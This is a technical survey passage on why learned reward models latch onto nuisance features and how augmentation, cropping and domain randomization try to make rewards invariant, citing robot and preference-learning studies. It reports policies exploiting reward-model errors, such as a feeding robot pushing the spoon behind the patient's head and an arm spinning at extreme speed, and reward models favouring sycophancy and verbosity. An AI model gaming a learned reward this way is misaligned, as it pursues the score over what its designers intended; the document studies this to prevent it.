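# Invariance training for reward models: augmentation, randomization and invariant risk minimization

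## How a learned reward comes to depend on the wrong features

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. The system's policy takes in a state, which is a description of the current situation, and returns an action. A run of states and actions is a trajectory, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over its trajectories. In a board game the rules supply the reward, but for most practical tasks somebody has to write it, which is laborious. Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016), in *Perceptual Reward Functions*, gave the example of a robot that folds origami, whose programmer would have to define what counts as a correct fold for each figure.

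Engineers therefore often train a second system, called a reward model, to supply the score. This learned function scores a state, a trajectory or a text response, and the policy then trains against that score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use for chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains for a high score.

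The good answers in a training set may also be the longer ones, and the successful robot runs may all have taken place on the same table under the same lighting. A reward model trained on these examples can learn to reward length or lighting instead of quality or success. Invariance training methods are meant to prevent this, so that the score depends on what matters for the task and stays the same when anything else changes.

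### Three ways to learn a reward

The most common source is the preference pair: two trajectories or two responses, with a label for the better one. The standard way to turn such labels into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

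The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward 2 higher for B gives B a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For language models, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. It still has an implicit reward, which is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under a fixed reference model. Problems with preference data therefore affect DPO too.

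Demonstrations are a second source. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain recordings of an expert. Many rewards fit any set of recordings, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) describes the usual rule, the maximum-entropy model. It assumes that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability exp(r(τ)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r) over all possible trajectories, and it looks for the reward that makes the recordings most probable.

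Nobody can compute Z for a robot with continuous movements, so in practice the reward function and the policy train against each other. The reward function learns to give high values to the expert's trajectories and low values to the policy's, while the policy learns to raise the values of its own trajectories. The reward function is then in effect a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and its output is called a discriminator reward. Any difference between the two sets of recordings helps the classifier, so if the expert worked at a white table and the policy works at a brown one, the reward function gives higher values to trajectories with a white table.

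### Nuisance features and invariance

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison the annotator sees, the large box is red and the small one blue, and the annotator always chooses the large box. Colour here is a nuisance feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but should not affect the reward. Researchers also call such a feature "spurious" or a "shortcut".

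In symbols, split whatever the reward model sees into a part c, which matters for the task, and a part n, which does not. The reward is invariant to n if

r(c, n) = r(c, n′) for every c and for every pair of values n and n′.

Repainting the box without changing anything else must not change the score. Which features count as nuisances and belong in n depends on the task. Colour belongs there when the task is to find a big box, but not when it is to sort laundry.

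It is less obvious whose judgement the definition refers to. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) assumes that human preferences stay the same when the spurious features change and the causal ones are fixed. But the paper also acknowledges that a spurious feature can influence annotators, for instance when they prefer longer or more formal answers of the same quality. The assumption makes more sense as a designer's decision about what the reward should track, such as a decision that length should not count even if the labels favour longer answers.

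The most direct way to make a reward invariant to a nuisance feature is to remove that feature before learning starts. Edwards and colleagues rewarded a policy for making its screen resemble a goal picture. They measured resemblance with a descriptor that records edges and shapes but not colour or texture, so the reward could not depend on colour. This works when the designer can name the nuisance feature and knows a representation that excludes it. Such a representation is usually unavailable for a paragraph of text or a camera image of a kitchen.

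### Why ordinary training does not sort them out

The default way to fit a reward model is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the data and minimizes the average loss. In the toy-box case, a reward for redness and a reward for size agree on every pair, so they have the same loss, which can be zero, and the objective does not favor either one. Held-out pairs do not separate them either, because they come from the same sessions, where the large box is also red.

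Hwang and colleagues tested this case in simulation with cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour within a task, and the preferred trajectory was always the one that handled the larger cube. A Bradley-Terry reward model using camera images had an accuracy of 0.833 on ordinary test pairs for the picking task and 1.000 for the pulling task. When the colours were swapped, its accuracy fell to 0.167 and 0.053, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the model had mostly learned the colour. With numerical state descriptions instead of images, accuracy fell less, from 0.980 to 0.540 on picking and from 1.000 to 0.987 on pushing. The shortcut a model takes evidently depends on how easy each feature is to read from the input.

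Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and one might hope that a few blue large boxes would settle the matter. Often they do not. Moya and colleagues worked out what DPO converges to when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the score differences stay small. Let Δ be the feature difference between the preferred and the rejected response, μ its average, and Σ the matrix of averages of products of its entries. The fitted weights θ, measured from the reference model, then satisfy

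Σθ = (2/β) μ,

where β is a constant that controls how closely the policy keeps to the reference. Take one causal and one nuisance feature, scale each so that its entry on the diagonal of Σ is 1, and call the off-diagonal entry ρ. The weight on the nuisance feature comes out as

θₙ = (2/β) (μₙ − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

In the formula, the nuisance feature can acquire weight in two ways. Preferred responses may have more of it on average (μₙ differs from zero), for instance because annotators like length. It may also be correlated with the causal feature (ρ differs from zero), in which case it receives some of the weight that belongs to the causal feature. Moya and colleagues conclude that the nuisance weight is "generically" nonzero.

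The weight on the nuisance feature is zero when μₙ equals ρμ_c exactly, meaning that the nuisance feature leads only by as much as its correlation with the causal feature would produce. That would roughly hold if annotators ignored the nuisance feature and the model could measure the causal feature without error. Neither condition is likely with real text, because annotators do respond to surface features and a reward model measures the quality of an answer only imprecisely. The formula breaks down when ρ is 1, as in the toy-box case, where infinitely many weightings fit equally well.

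More data of the same kind does not help, because μ and Σ are properties of the source and do not change as the sample grows. Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance at deployment into an estimation term, which shrinks as data accumulate, and a shift term, which does not. The shift term does harm only if the correlation changes in the wrong direction after training. In their test with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 0.25 however many pairs they added. They also trained a language model on invented hotel comparisons in which price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while lobby size, building age and a few other attributes were only correlated with it. The model chose correctly in 92% of ordinary test pairs, in 74% when the correlation was removed, and in 64% when it was reversed. The hotel data are synthetic and the derivation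 holds strictly only for small score differences, so these results illustrate the mechanism but do not show how large the effect is in a commercial system.

Rewards learned from demonstrations can also depend on the wrong features. Experts who do the same task well still have habits, such as a favourite route or a preferred grip. Ovinnikov and colleagues argue that if the engineer pools their recordings under the single label "expert", the states that particular experts prefer to visit become correlated with the label, and the learned reward comes to depend on those habits as if they were part of the goal.

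Preference data for language models is hardly more controlled. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that companies often gather it opportunistically, by showing a user two answers to a query and recording which one the user picks. Nobody arranges for length and quality to vary separately. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, for features that predict the label. Most of the features it found were structural, such as length thresholds, counts of list items and formatting markers. In the benchmark's safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label with an odds ratio of 161, but this doesn't establish that they are a nuisance feature, because a refusal is often the right reply to a dangerous request. In the section made of ties, where the labels should carry no signal, length still predicted them with an odds ratio of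 2.0.

Trained reward models show similar biases. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreement with whatever the user believes). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds overconfidence, the position of the answer, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details, and reports that such biases persist in state-of-the-art reward models. Many of these features are partly informative about quality, which makes them harder to remove than an irrelevant feature such as the colour of a box.

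### Three robot tasks with known rewards

The evidence so far concerns which of two items a reward model ranks higher. The clearest early study of what happens when a policy trains on a learned reward is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), by Tien, He and colleagues. They chose simulated tasks with a known true reward, hid that reward from the learner, and examined what it learned. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it must scratch a given spot on a person's arm.

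The experiments gave the reward model favourable conditions. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then degraded its behaviour by replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories of varying quality, which they compared in all 52,326 possible pairs. They used the true reward to label the pairs, so the labels contained no human errors. The reward model received every feature it needed to work out the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward for a million steps and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

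| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 against 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 against 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 against 10.3 |

These reward models were good by the usual standard of machine learning, ranking more than nine in ten unseen pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them mostly failed. If policy training had simply gone badly, the learned reward would have scored the competent policy higher. The last column shows that it scored the failing policy higher in all three tasks. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has low test error but leads to poor behaviour once a policy optimizes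 it.

In a feeding task, food reaches the mouth when the distance between spoon and mouth falls to zero, and distance is never negative. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached from in front of the face. There, distance almost perfectly matches the signed difference in position, which falls to zero at the mouth and turns negative behind it. The reward model learned the signed difference. It correctly ranked feeding above spilling, but it gave a still higher score to a spoon that went past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A correct reward would rise until the spoon reached the mouth and then fall, whereas the learned reward kept rising at a nearly constant rate.

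In this case the reward model used a causal feature, the difference in position, in the wrong form, and no irrelevant input was involved. The missing invariance is a symmetry. As far as distance goes, a spoon two centimetres past the mouth should score the same as one two centimetres short of it. The split into c and n still applies if n is the side of the mouth the spoon is on, but that feature would not appear separately in a list of inputs.

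Reacher is closer to the textbook case. Its true reward depends only on the distance between the arm's tip and the target and on the force applied, but the reward model's input also included the joint angles, their angular velocities and the target's coordinates. Tien and colleagues found that removing these distractors drastically improved the policy's performance, and that performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Velocity was the main cause. High-velocity states had slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the model gave velocity a slight positive weight. The arm then folded up and spun at velocities far above any in the training data, and the model gave this a very high reward.

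Removing the distractors did not improve Feeding, as expected given the cause of that failure. In Itch Scratching, the policy still failed without the distractors, and performance rose sharply only after the experimenters added a "has scratched" indicator to the input, which already contained everything needed to compute it. More data did help in Feeding, where increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 0.057 to 0.603. Another Feeding run in the same paper reached 0.973 with a learned reward. In HalfCheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly correct with 7,140 or more pairs. The failures occur in tasks whose reward combines several features, and their size depends on details of the setup that nobody would know to check without the true reward.

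### The policy chooses its own inputs

An image classifier that has learned a shortcut makes mistakes only as often as it meets images on which the shortcut fails. The problem is worse for a reward model because a policy is optimized against it. The learned reward can be written as the true reward plus an error, r̂ = r + e. Training keeps e small on average over the training pairs, but the policy then maximizes r + e over everything it can reach, so it gains from a large positive e just as it gains from a large r. An error in states that no test pair covers may therefore determine the policy's whole behaviour. As the policy improves by the learned reward, it moves into states that the reward model never saw, where the model's scores are least reliable, and those scores draw it further from the training data. The optimization itself causes this distribution shift, even if the environment stays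 the same. Overoptimization is the stage at which a higher learned reward no longer improves the true objective, or worsens it.

Tien and colleagues compared a small reward network with a larger one, using a distance between reward functions that is zero when two rewards favour the same behaviour. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the states from reward training (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that policies visited after optimization (0.707 against 0.598). Noisy labels had a similar effect. When a simulated user mislabelled under 3% of pairs, test accuracy matched or exceeded that with perfect labels, but the policies did far worse. Across their experiments, a model with validation accuracy of 0.995 could produce a worse policy than one with 0.985. Accuracy on held-out pairs, the figure that developers can most easily check, is therefore a poor guide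 to how well a reward will work when a policy is optimized against it.

Two obvious fixes failed in the same study. The experimenters penalized the policy whenever a fixed classifier judged that it had strayed from the training states, but performance got worse, apparently because the penalty gave the policy another learned function to exploit. They also collected new labels fifty times on trajectories from the latest policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This was a preliminary trial of one re-labelling schedule, so it doesn't settle what much broader data would do.

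Methods that try to do better differ in where the knowledge of the invariance comes from and whether the invariance lasts once a policy optimizes the reward. In Feeding, the side of the mouth is irrelevant to distance. A designer can supply that knowledge by altering the inputs, or annotators can supply it by marking what should not count. It may also be possible to infer it by comparing data gathered under different conditions. A reward model that treats both sides of the mouth alike on every test pair may still contain some other error, and a million training steps give the policy ample opportunity to reach it.

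## Altering images and randomizing simulators

The designer of a reward often knows what should not affect it. For example, lighting has nothing to do with whether a robot has stacked its blocks, so an engineer can use augmentation, randomly brightening or darkening the training images while keeping their labels. If the images come from a simulator, the engineer can instead vary the simulated lighting, the colour of the table or the friction of the floor. This is domain randomization, which *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) describes as augmentation extended from data sets to simulators.

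Altering a feature is easier than removing it, which is what Edwards and colleagues did with colour. Augmentation only requires a way to change the feature while keeping everything else the same. For example, any image editor can change the brightness of a photograph, but nobody can write a function that keeps everything in it except the lighting.

The formula for the nuisance weight shows why this should work. If an engineer recolours every object at random, each colour becomes equally common among preferred and rejected items, and colour has no relation to size. Then μₙ and ρ are both zero, and so is the weight on colour. The random colour must replace the original one, because a slight change to the original leaves part of the correlation, which the reward model can still use.

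### The loss, the penalty and the average

Write t for a random alteration, such as a change of brightness by a random amount. Ordinary training on preference pairs minimizes the average of a loss ℓ(r(A), r(B), y), where y is the label that marks the better item. Augmentation minimizes the same loss averaged over alterations as well:

L_aug(r) = E over (A, B, y) of E over t, t′ of [ ℓ( r(tA), r(t′B), y ) ].

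Drawing t and t′ separately matters. If the same brightening were applied to both images and added two points to each score, the two points would cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model that strongly favors bright rooms would then have the same loss as one with no such preference.

With numerical labels, the effect of augmentation can be worked out exactly. Suppose the label is a true reward R and the loss is the squared error. Then

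E over t of [ (r(tx) − R)² ] = ( E over t of [r(tx)] − R )² + Var over t of [r(tx)].

The last term is the variance of the score across altered copies of the same input, so training on altered copies already penalizes a reward that changes with the lighting. With preference labels and small variations, the penalty is approximately the variance of the score difference multiplied by ½p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. This factor is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and about 0.005 at p = 0.99, so the penalty does little to make the scores invariant once the model ranks a pair confidently.

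A consistency penalty keeps up the pressure. It compares two altered copies of one input directly:

L(r) = L_aug(r) + λ · E over x, t, t′ of [ ( r(tx) − r(t′x) )² ].

The penalty needs no labels, so the engineer can compute it on any trajectory, including the large majority that no annotator has seen. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength, and it must be small enough that the labels still influence the model, because a reward model that gives every input the same score has a penalty of zero.

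The engineer can also build the invariance into the function itself by averaging:

r̄(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ over g in G of r(gx).

The alterations in G form a group, meaning that applying two in a row gives another member of G and that each can be undone. Altering x before computing r̄ only reorders the terms in the sum, so r̄ is exactly invariant for any r. The simplest case is left-right mirroring, where the two members of G are mirroring the image and leaving it unchanged.

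Exact invariance does not make a reward correct. In Feeding, the learned reward kept rising at a nearly constant rate as the spoon passed the mouth. If a reward were exactly linear in the spoon's signed distance from the mouth, averaging it with its mirror image would cancel the slope, and the spoon's position would no longer affect the score. The averaging therefore has to be part of training, so that the model must explain the labels with a symmetric function. Most alterations of images do not form a group, because a crop discards pixels and strong brightening turns different greys into the same white, so in practice engineers average over a few random alterations and get an approximate invariance.

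### Shifted images and cropped clips

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, showed how much one simple image alteration can help in reinforcement learning. They used the DeepMind Control Suite, whose simulated tasks include balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk, and gave the policy only camera images of 84 by 84 pixels. Without augmentation, performance fell as the image network grew from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, a clear sign of overfitting.

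To fix this, they padded each image by 4 pixels on every side, repeating the border pixels, and then cut out a random window of the original size. This shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels in each direction. They chose a new random shift each time the training algorithm drew an image from its store of past experience. With the shifts, networks of all sizes performed about equally well, and better than before.

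They also defined which alterations are legitimate. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total future reward that a policy can expect after taking action a in state s. An alteration f with random setting ν qualifies if

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every s, a and ν.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn Q by moving Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the next state. Kostrikov and colleagues averaged that target over two shifted copies of the next image, and averaged the training error over two shifted copies of the current image. After 500,000 steps, their policy scored 921 on the walking task, against 964 for a policy that received the simulator's internal state directly. On a running task the scores were 660 and 772.

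They warn that alterations commonly used in object recognition, such as flips and rotations, would often change the reward in a control task. Their condition on Q is also stricter than a reward model needs. A mirror image of a pole leaning on its cart deserves the same reward as the original, but it calls for a push in the opposite direction. Engineers can therefore train a reward model that scores only states with some alterations that would teach a policy the wrong actions.

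In these experiments the simulator supplied the true reward, and the shifts regularized the policy and its value estimates. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, applied the idea to the reward model, and to their knowledge they were the first to design an augmentation for one. Their reward model learns from preferences between two short clips of behaviour through the Bradley-Terry formula. Their augmentation, temporal cropping, trims the clips on the assumption that a person who prefers one clip to another would still prefer it if each started a little later or ended a little earlier.

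The procedure takes a labelled pair of clips, each 60 steps long. It picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps, crops each clip to that length from its own random starting point, and trains on the two crops with the original label. The crops have the same length because the model adds up the reward over a clip, so a longer clip could have a higher total simply because it has more steps. Because the starting points differ, the model cannot rely on the exact alignment of the two clips.

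*SURF* also uses pseudo-labelling. The reward model labels pairs of clips that no teacher has compared, and training uses those labels only where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. This reduces the number of teacher labels needed but cannot correct a shortcut, because a model that has learned to prefer red boxes will confidently label new pairs by redness and then train on those labels.

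Park and colleagues tested SURF on simulated locomotion and six robot-arm tasks. On Window Open, 400 preference queries were enough for SURF to match a policy trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 2,500 for comparable performance. With equal numbers of queries, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six arm tasks and matched the true-reward policy on four.

They also measured each component's contribution on a walking task with 100 queries. Cropping helped both with and without pseudo-labels. Multiplying the state by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less, and adding random noise made performance worse. Combining either of these with cropping brought no further gain. The amount of cropping mattered little, although the widest range they tried did slightly worse than the next widest.

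These experiments test a learned reward under optimization, since Park and colleagues trained a policy on it and measured the result with the true reward. The conditions were favourable, though, because a program answered the queries from the true reward without errors, new queries kept arriving while the policy trained, and the policy was tested in the same environment. The results show that augmentation can cut the number of labels by a factor of about six on one task, but the table, camera and robot never changed, so it remains untested whether the reward would still work if they did. Augmentation alone is not enough for discriminator rewards, because the classifier can still use any difference that the alterations leave in place.

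### Randomizing the simulator

Augmentation can shift or recolour a recorded video of a robot pushing a box, but it can't show what would have happened on a rougher floor. A simulator can produce that episode by changing the floor's friction and running the push again.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, credit the basic form of the method to Tobin and colleagues, who published it in 2017. The engineer lists the simulator's adjustable parameters, such as friction, motor strength or the texture of the walls, and gives each one a range. At the start of every training episode, the program draws a value for each parameter uniformly from its range, builds that version of the simulated world, and lets the policy act in it. If ξ stands for one complete setting, p for the distribution of settings, and J(π, ξ) for the total reward that policy π collects under setting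 ξ, training looks for

π* = the policy that maximizes E over ξ ~ p of [ J(π, ξ) ].

Researchers randomize simulators in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation to the policy. Early successes included a drone controller trained only on synthetic images and an OpenAI robot hand that learned entirely in simulation to manipulate objects.

Labels cost nothing in this setting because the simulator knows the exact position of every object. It computes the true reward R(s) from those numbers, and the appearance of the scene plays no part in the calculation. The same state can be drawn a thousand times with different lamps and textures, which gives a thousand images with one exact reward. To train a reward model r on such images, the engineer minimizes

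E over ξ, s of [ ( r(image(s, ξ)) − R(s) )² ].

Preference labels are just as easy to produce, since a program can compare the true rewards of two clips, as Park and colleagues' did. But the method only transfers a known reward from the simulator's numbers to images, so somebody must first write the true reward in terms of those numbers. That takes one line of code for a robot that reaches for a target, but writing a reward for folding origami is the problem reward models were meant to solve, and randomization doesn't help with it.

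Mehta and colleagues point out that domain randomization may change any part of the task except the reward function and the discount factor. The engineer keeps the reward function fixed, and the policy must learn to earn that reward under every setting. The policy should ignore nuisance features of appearance, such as the colour of the floor, but not physical parameters such as friction, because a box on a rough floor needs a harder push. A reward model that scores where the box ends up should ignore both.

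### What is proved about the gap to reality

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked how much reward a policy can lose when it moves from randomized simulators to the real world without any real training data. They treat the simulator as a set of M variants with the same states, actions and rewards but different physics. They assume that one of the variants is exactly the real world, although nobody knows which one, and that training finds the policy with the highest average reward over all M. The sim-to-real gap is

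Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real),

that is, the reward that the best possible policy for the real world collects over H steps, minus the reward that π collects there. The gap can never exceed H.

Chen and colleagues also assume that from any state some policy can reach any other state within D steps on average. They construct a case that violates this assumption, in which the gap grows in proportion to H, so randomization is useless. Intuitively, a robot in an unknown world has to try things out, which is safe only if it can recover.

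Under these assumptions the gap is at most a constant times

D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) ).

If the task lasts a hundred times longer, the gap grows only about tenfold, so the loss per step shrinks. If any two variants also differ noticeably in at least one situation, the gap grows only as a power of log H, which is far slower. Chen and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every policy has a gap of at least order √(DMH), so growth with √H is unavoidable in the general case.

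Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M variants. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most C. Losses cannot be negative, so its loss in the real world is at most M times C, even if all of its losses fall there. Chen and colleagues then construct a policy that loses at most C in every variant. If the variants are distinguishable, this policy visits the situations in which they behave differently, discards the variants that do not fit what happens, and follows the best policy for the one that remains. Otherwise, they use an algorithm from the theory of learning in an unknown environment.

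A policy trained on randomized physics needs memory to adapt to the physics it encounters. A box on ice and a box on rubber look the same until something pushes them, and a policy that receives only the current state cannot use the result of an earlier push. A policy with memory can push once, observe how far the box slides, and adjust. Training on randomized physics rewards this behaviour, so no one has to program it. Engineers either use recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, or give the policy a fixed number of its past states and actions.

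The bound is encouraging for long tasks, but it does not justify randomizing everything. Three parameters with ten settings each make M = 1,000 and M³ a billion. Even ignoring the other factors, the bound falls below the trivial limit of H only for tasks longer than a billion steps. The lower bound grows only with √M, so the true gap may be much smaller. For continuous parameters, a related theorem replaces M with the probability that a random draw lands close to the real world, and the gap bound grows as that probability shrinks. If several parameters have ranges ten times wider than necessary, such a draw becomes very rare.

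All of this concerns a policy that trains on the exact reward, and it depends mostly on the assumption that the real world is one of the variants. That assumption is the mathematical form of the claim that the designer knows what can vary.

### How wide the ranges should be

Engineers have mostly set the randomization ranges by hand. According to Mehta and colleagues, a failed transfer gives no clear sign of its cause, so engineers adjust the ranges by trial and error.

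Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, proposed optimizing the distribution of simulator settings. An inner loop trains a policy on the current distribution, and an outer loop tests that policy in the target world and adjusts the distribution to raise the score. They randomized masses, damping and gravity for two simulated walking robots and transferred the policies from one physics simulator to another, which stood in for reality. Policies trained on the optimized distributions scored 102% and 80% higher on average than policies trained on the default distribution, so the choice of distribution matters. But the default used no domain knowledge, and each step of the outer loop requires a new training run. The method also needs access to the target world, which domain randomization is supposed to make unnecessary.

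Mehta and colleagues keep the target out of training and search within the ranges for useful settings. In their example, a simulated spacecraft has to land softly. Its main engine has a default strength of 13, which they varied between 8 and 20. Weak engines make the task harder. Policies trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than policies trained on all of it, so much of the training under uniform sampling had gone to easy cases.

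People usually don't know in advance which simulator settings will be hard for a policy, so Mehta and colleagues train a second system to find them. A classifier learns to tell the policy's trajectories in the default simulator from its trajectories in altered ones, and the second system earns reward for proposing settings in which the classifier succeeds. Once the policy has learned to cope with a setting, its trajectories there resemble the default ones again, and the second system moves on to other settings. They tested the trained policies on two real robot-arm tasks, with 125 trials per method and condition. These policies did as well as or better than policies trained on uniformly sampled settings, and their results varied less.

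The same paper gives an example of a range that is too wide. In an early version, the engine strength went down to 6, where the craft always hits the ground too fast. The search concentrated on these impossible settings because the policy kept failing there, and training produced degenerate policies. Uniform sampling would also have wasted episodes on these settings, but they do more harm to a method that seeks out difficult ones.

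Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, start narrow and widen the distribution only as fast as the policy can follow. Their method, DORAEMON, solves

maximize the entropy of p, subject to P(success) ≥ α.

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution p is, and P(success) is the policy's success rate under p. Each update may change p only slightly. If the success rate drops below α, the method moves back to a distribution on which the policy succeeds more often. Tiboni and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the policy may fail on up to half of its training episodes. A higher α keeps the distribution narrower, and did not improve generalization in their tests.

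In their test on a real robot, an arm had to push a box, weighted off centre, to within 3 cm of a target. They compared five ways of randomizing 17 physical parameters.

| Training distribution | Success in simulation, full range | Success on the real robot (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed simulator | 15% | 13% |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| Widened by performance at the edges of the range (AutoDR) | 30% | 27% |
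| Fitted towards a given reference range (LSDR) | 38% | 47% |
| Widened while success stays at or above α (DORAEMON) | 67% | 60% |

Policies trained on the full range from the start learned nothing useful and did worse than those trained with no variation. This is the clearest evidence that more randomization is not always better. The difference between 60% and 47% on the real robot is 18 successes versus 14 in 30 trials each and could be due to chance, but the larger gap in simulation comes from 10,000 trials.

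DORAEMON requires a rule that decides whether an episode succeeded. In a simulator with a known goal, this rule is easier to supply than 17 well-chosen ranges. If a learned reward model supplied the rule, the guarantee would become circular, because settings in which the policy exploited the reward model would count as successes. The method would then widen the distribution towards those settings.

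### Distractions that nobody sampled

Chen, Vuong, Mehta, Tiboni and Kostrikov all train the policy on a true reward that the simulator computes, and their results do not carry over to learned rewards in any simple way. The policy is the harder case in one respect, because one wrong action leads to a state where the next action is more likely to be wrong, while a reward model can misjudge one image without affecting its score for the next. But training a policy on a learned reward amounts to a search for inputs on which the reward model errs, and a policy faces no such search for its own errors.

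Stone and colleagues measured how augmented policies perform when the scene changes in ways the augmentation did not cover. Their Distracting Control Suite adds random video backgrounds, random object colours and a moving camera to six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, without changing the physics or the true reward. They tested two learning algorithms, each with the kind of random image shifts that Kostrikov and colleagues used.

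On the undistracted tasks, the shifts raised average scores from 265 to 836 for one algorithm and from 372 to 820 for the other. When Stone and colleagues tested these policies with distractions absent from training, the policies were fairly robust to changes of colour, less robust to changes of camera, and very sensitive to changes of background. Mixing a video into the original background with a weight below one tenth halved their scores. Invariance to small shifts evidently gives little protection against new backgrounds.

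Stone and colleagues also tried training with the distractions present. Training with varied background videos improved performance on unseen backgrounds, but adding more videos eventually stopped helping. Training with random colours made hardly any difference. When all three distractions were present in both training and testing, the augmented policies scored between about 170 and 340 at the "easy" level and between about 90 and 170 at the "medium" level, compared with about 800 on the clean tasks. At the medium level with moving distractions, they scored only slightly higher than a policy whose camera pointed away from the scene.

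The distractions also did more harm together than their separate effects would predict. In one easy condition, an algorithm kept 81% of its score under camera changes, 101% under colour changes and 41% under new backgrounds. If these effects were independent, it would have kept 33% with all three together, but it kept only 21%. A designer who tests nuisance features one at a time will therefore overestimate robustness to their combination. All of these runs stopped at 500,000 steps and used algorithms from 2020 or earlier with their published settings, so training on varied scenes might do better with longer runs, newer algorithms or tuned settings. The scores are still evidence against assuming that a model will learn to ignore a nuisance feature just because it varies during training.

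### Using a predicted reward in a changed scene

Wang, Fang and Hager (2024), in *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, test a learned reward under a change of scene. In simulation, where the true reward is available, they train a policy along with a reward predictor that estimates the true reward from the camera image and the action. Then the appearance of the environment changes and the true reward is no longer available, as happens when a robot leaves the simulator. They freeze the reward predictor and continue to train the policy in the new environment on the predicted rewards alone.

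This relies on the reward predictor's surviving a change of appearance better than the policy does. Wang and colleagues give two reasons to expect so. Errors in actions accumulate over an episode. And some errors in the reward do no harm. If the predictor returns

r̂ = k·r + b, with k greater than 0,

then the best policy for r̂ is also the best policy for r. In a walking task with a new background, they found that the predictions had shrunk in roughly this way, with some additional noise. The argument needs episodes of fixed length, as in these tasks. Where an episode can end early, a positive b is a payment for every extra step and can change which policy is best.

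They also chose a learning algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. Earlier theory shows that a policy trained this way on one reward also does reasonably well on a set of similar rewards. The set covers only moderate errors in the training reward, so the result doesn't apply if that reward is badly wrong somewhere.

Wang and colleagues used six simulated tasks with video backgrounds, each in an easy and a hard version. They started with a policy trained with strong augmentation, which blends each image with a random photograph. Training it on predicted rewards gave the best average score in 10 of the 12 cases. The largest gain was in balancing a pole on a cart with hard backgrounds, where the score rose from 303 to 860. With the same kind of backgrounds, the score for spinning an object with a finger rose only from 151 to 193, still close to failure, and the score for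 fast walking fell from 171 to 154. Wang and colleagues suspect that the predicted reward in the walking task had become too inaccurate to help.

They then tested the method on the Distracting Control Suite, raising the intensity of the distractions in steps from 0.1 to 0.5. The method clearly beat the alternatives in five of the six environments. The average improvement was largest at an intensity of 0.4, reaching about 50% after 10,000 further training steps and about 70% after 50,000. It was smaller at 0.5 because the predictions got worse.

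The last test used a real robot arm, which had to move its gripper to a red disc on a table after training only in simulation. The augmented policy succeeded in about half of 25 attempts. It sometimes failed by moving to the same edge of the table wherever the disc was. After further training on predicted rewards, it succeeded in about 70% of attempts, or about four or five more successes.

The predicted reward improved the policy despite being imperfect, which is so far the best evidence that a learned reward can remain useful when the scene changes. By contrast, the policies that Tien and colleagues trained on accurate rewards mostly failed. Two differences probably explain much of this contrast. The predictor here learned from exact numerical rewards instead of comparisons. The policy was also already competent when it began to optimize the predicted reward, so it started near the states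 the predictor was trained on, and it trained for 50,000 steps, against a million in the earlier study. A policy that started from scratch or trained for longer would have had more opportunity to find the predictor's errors.

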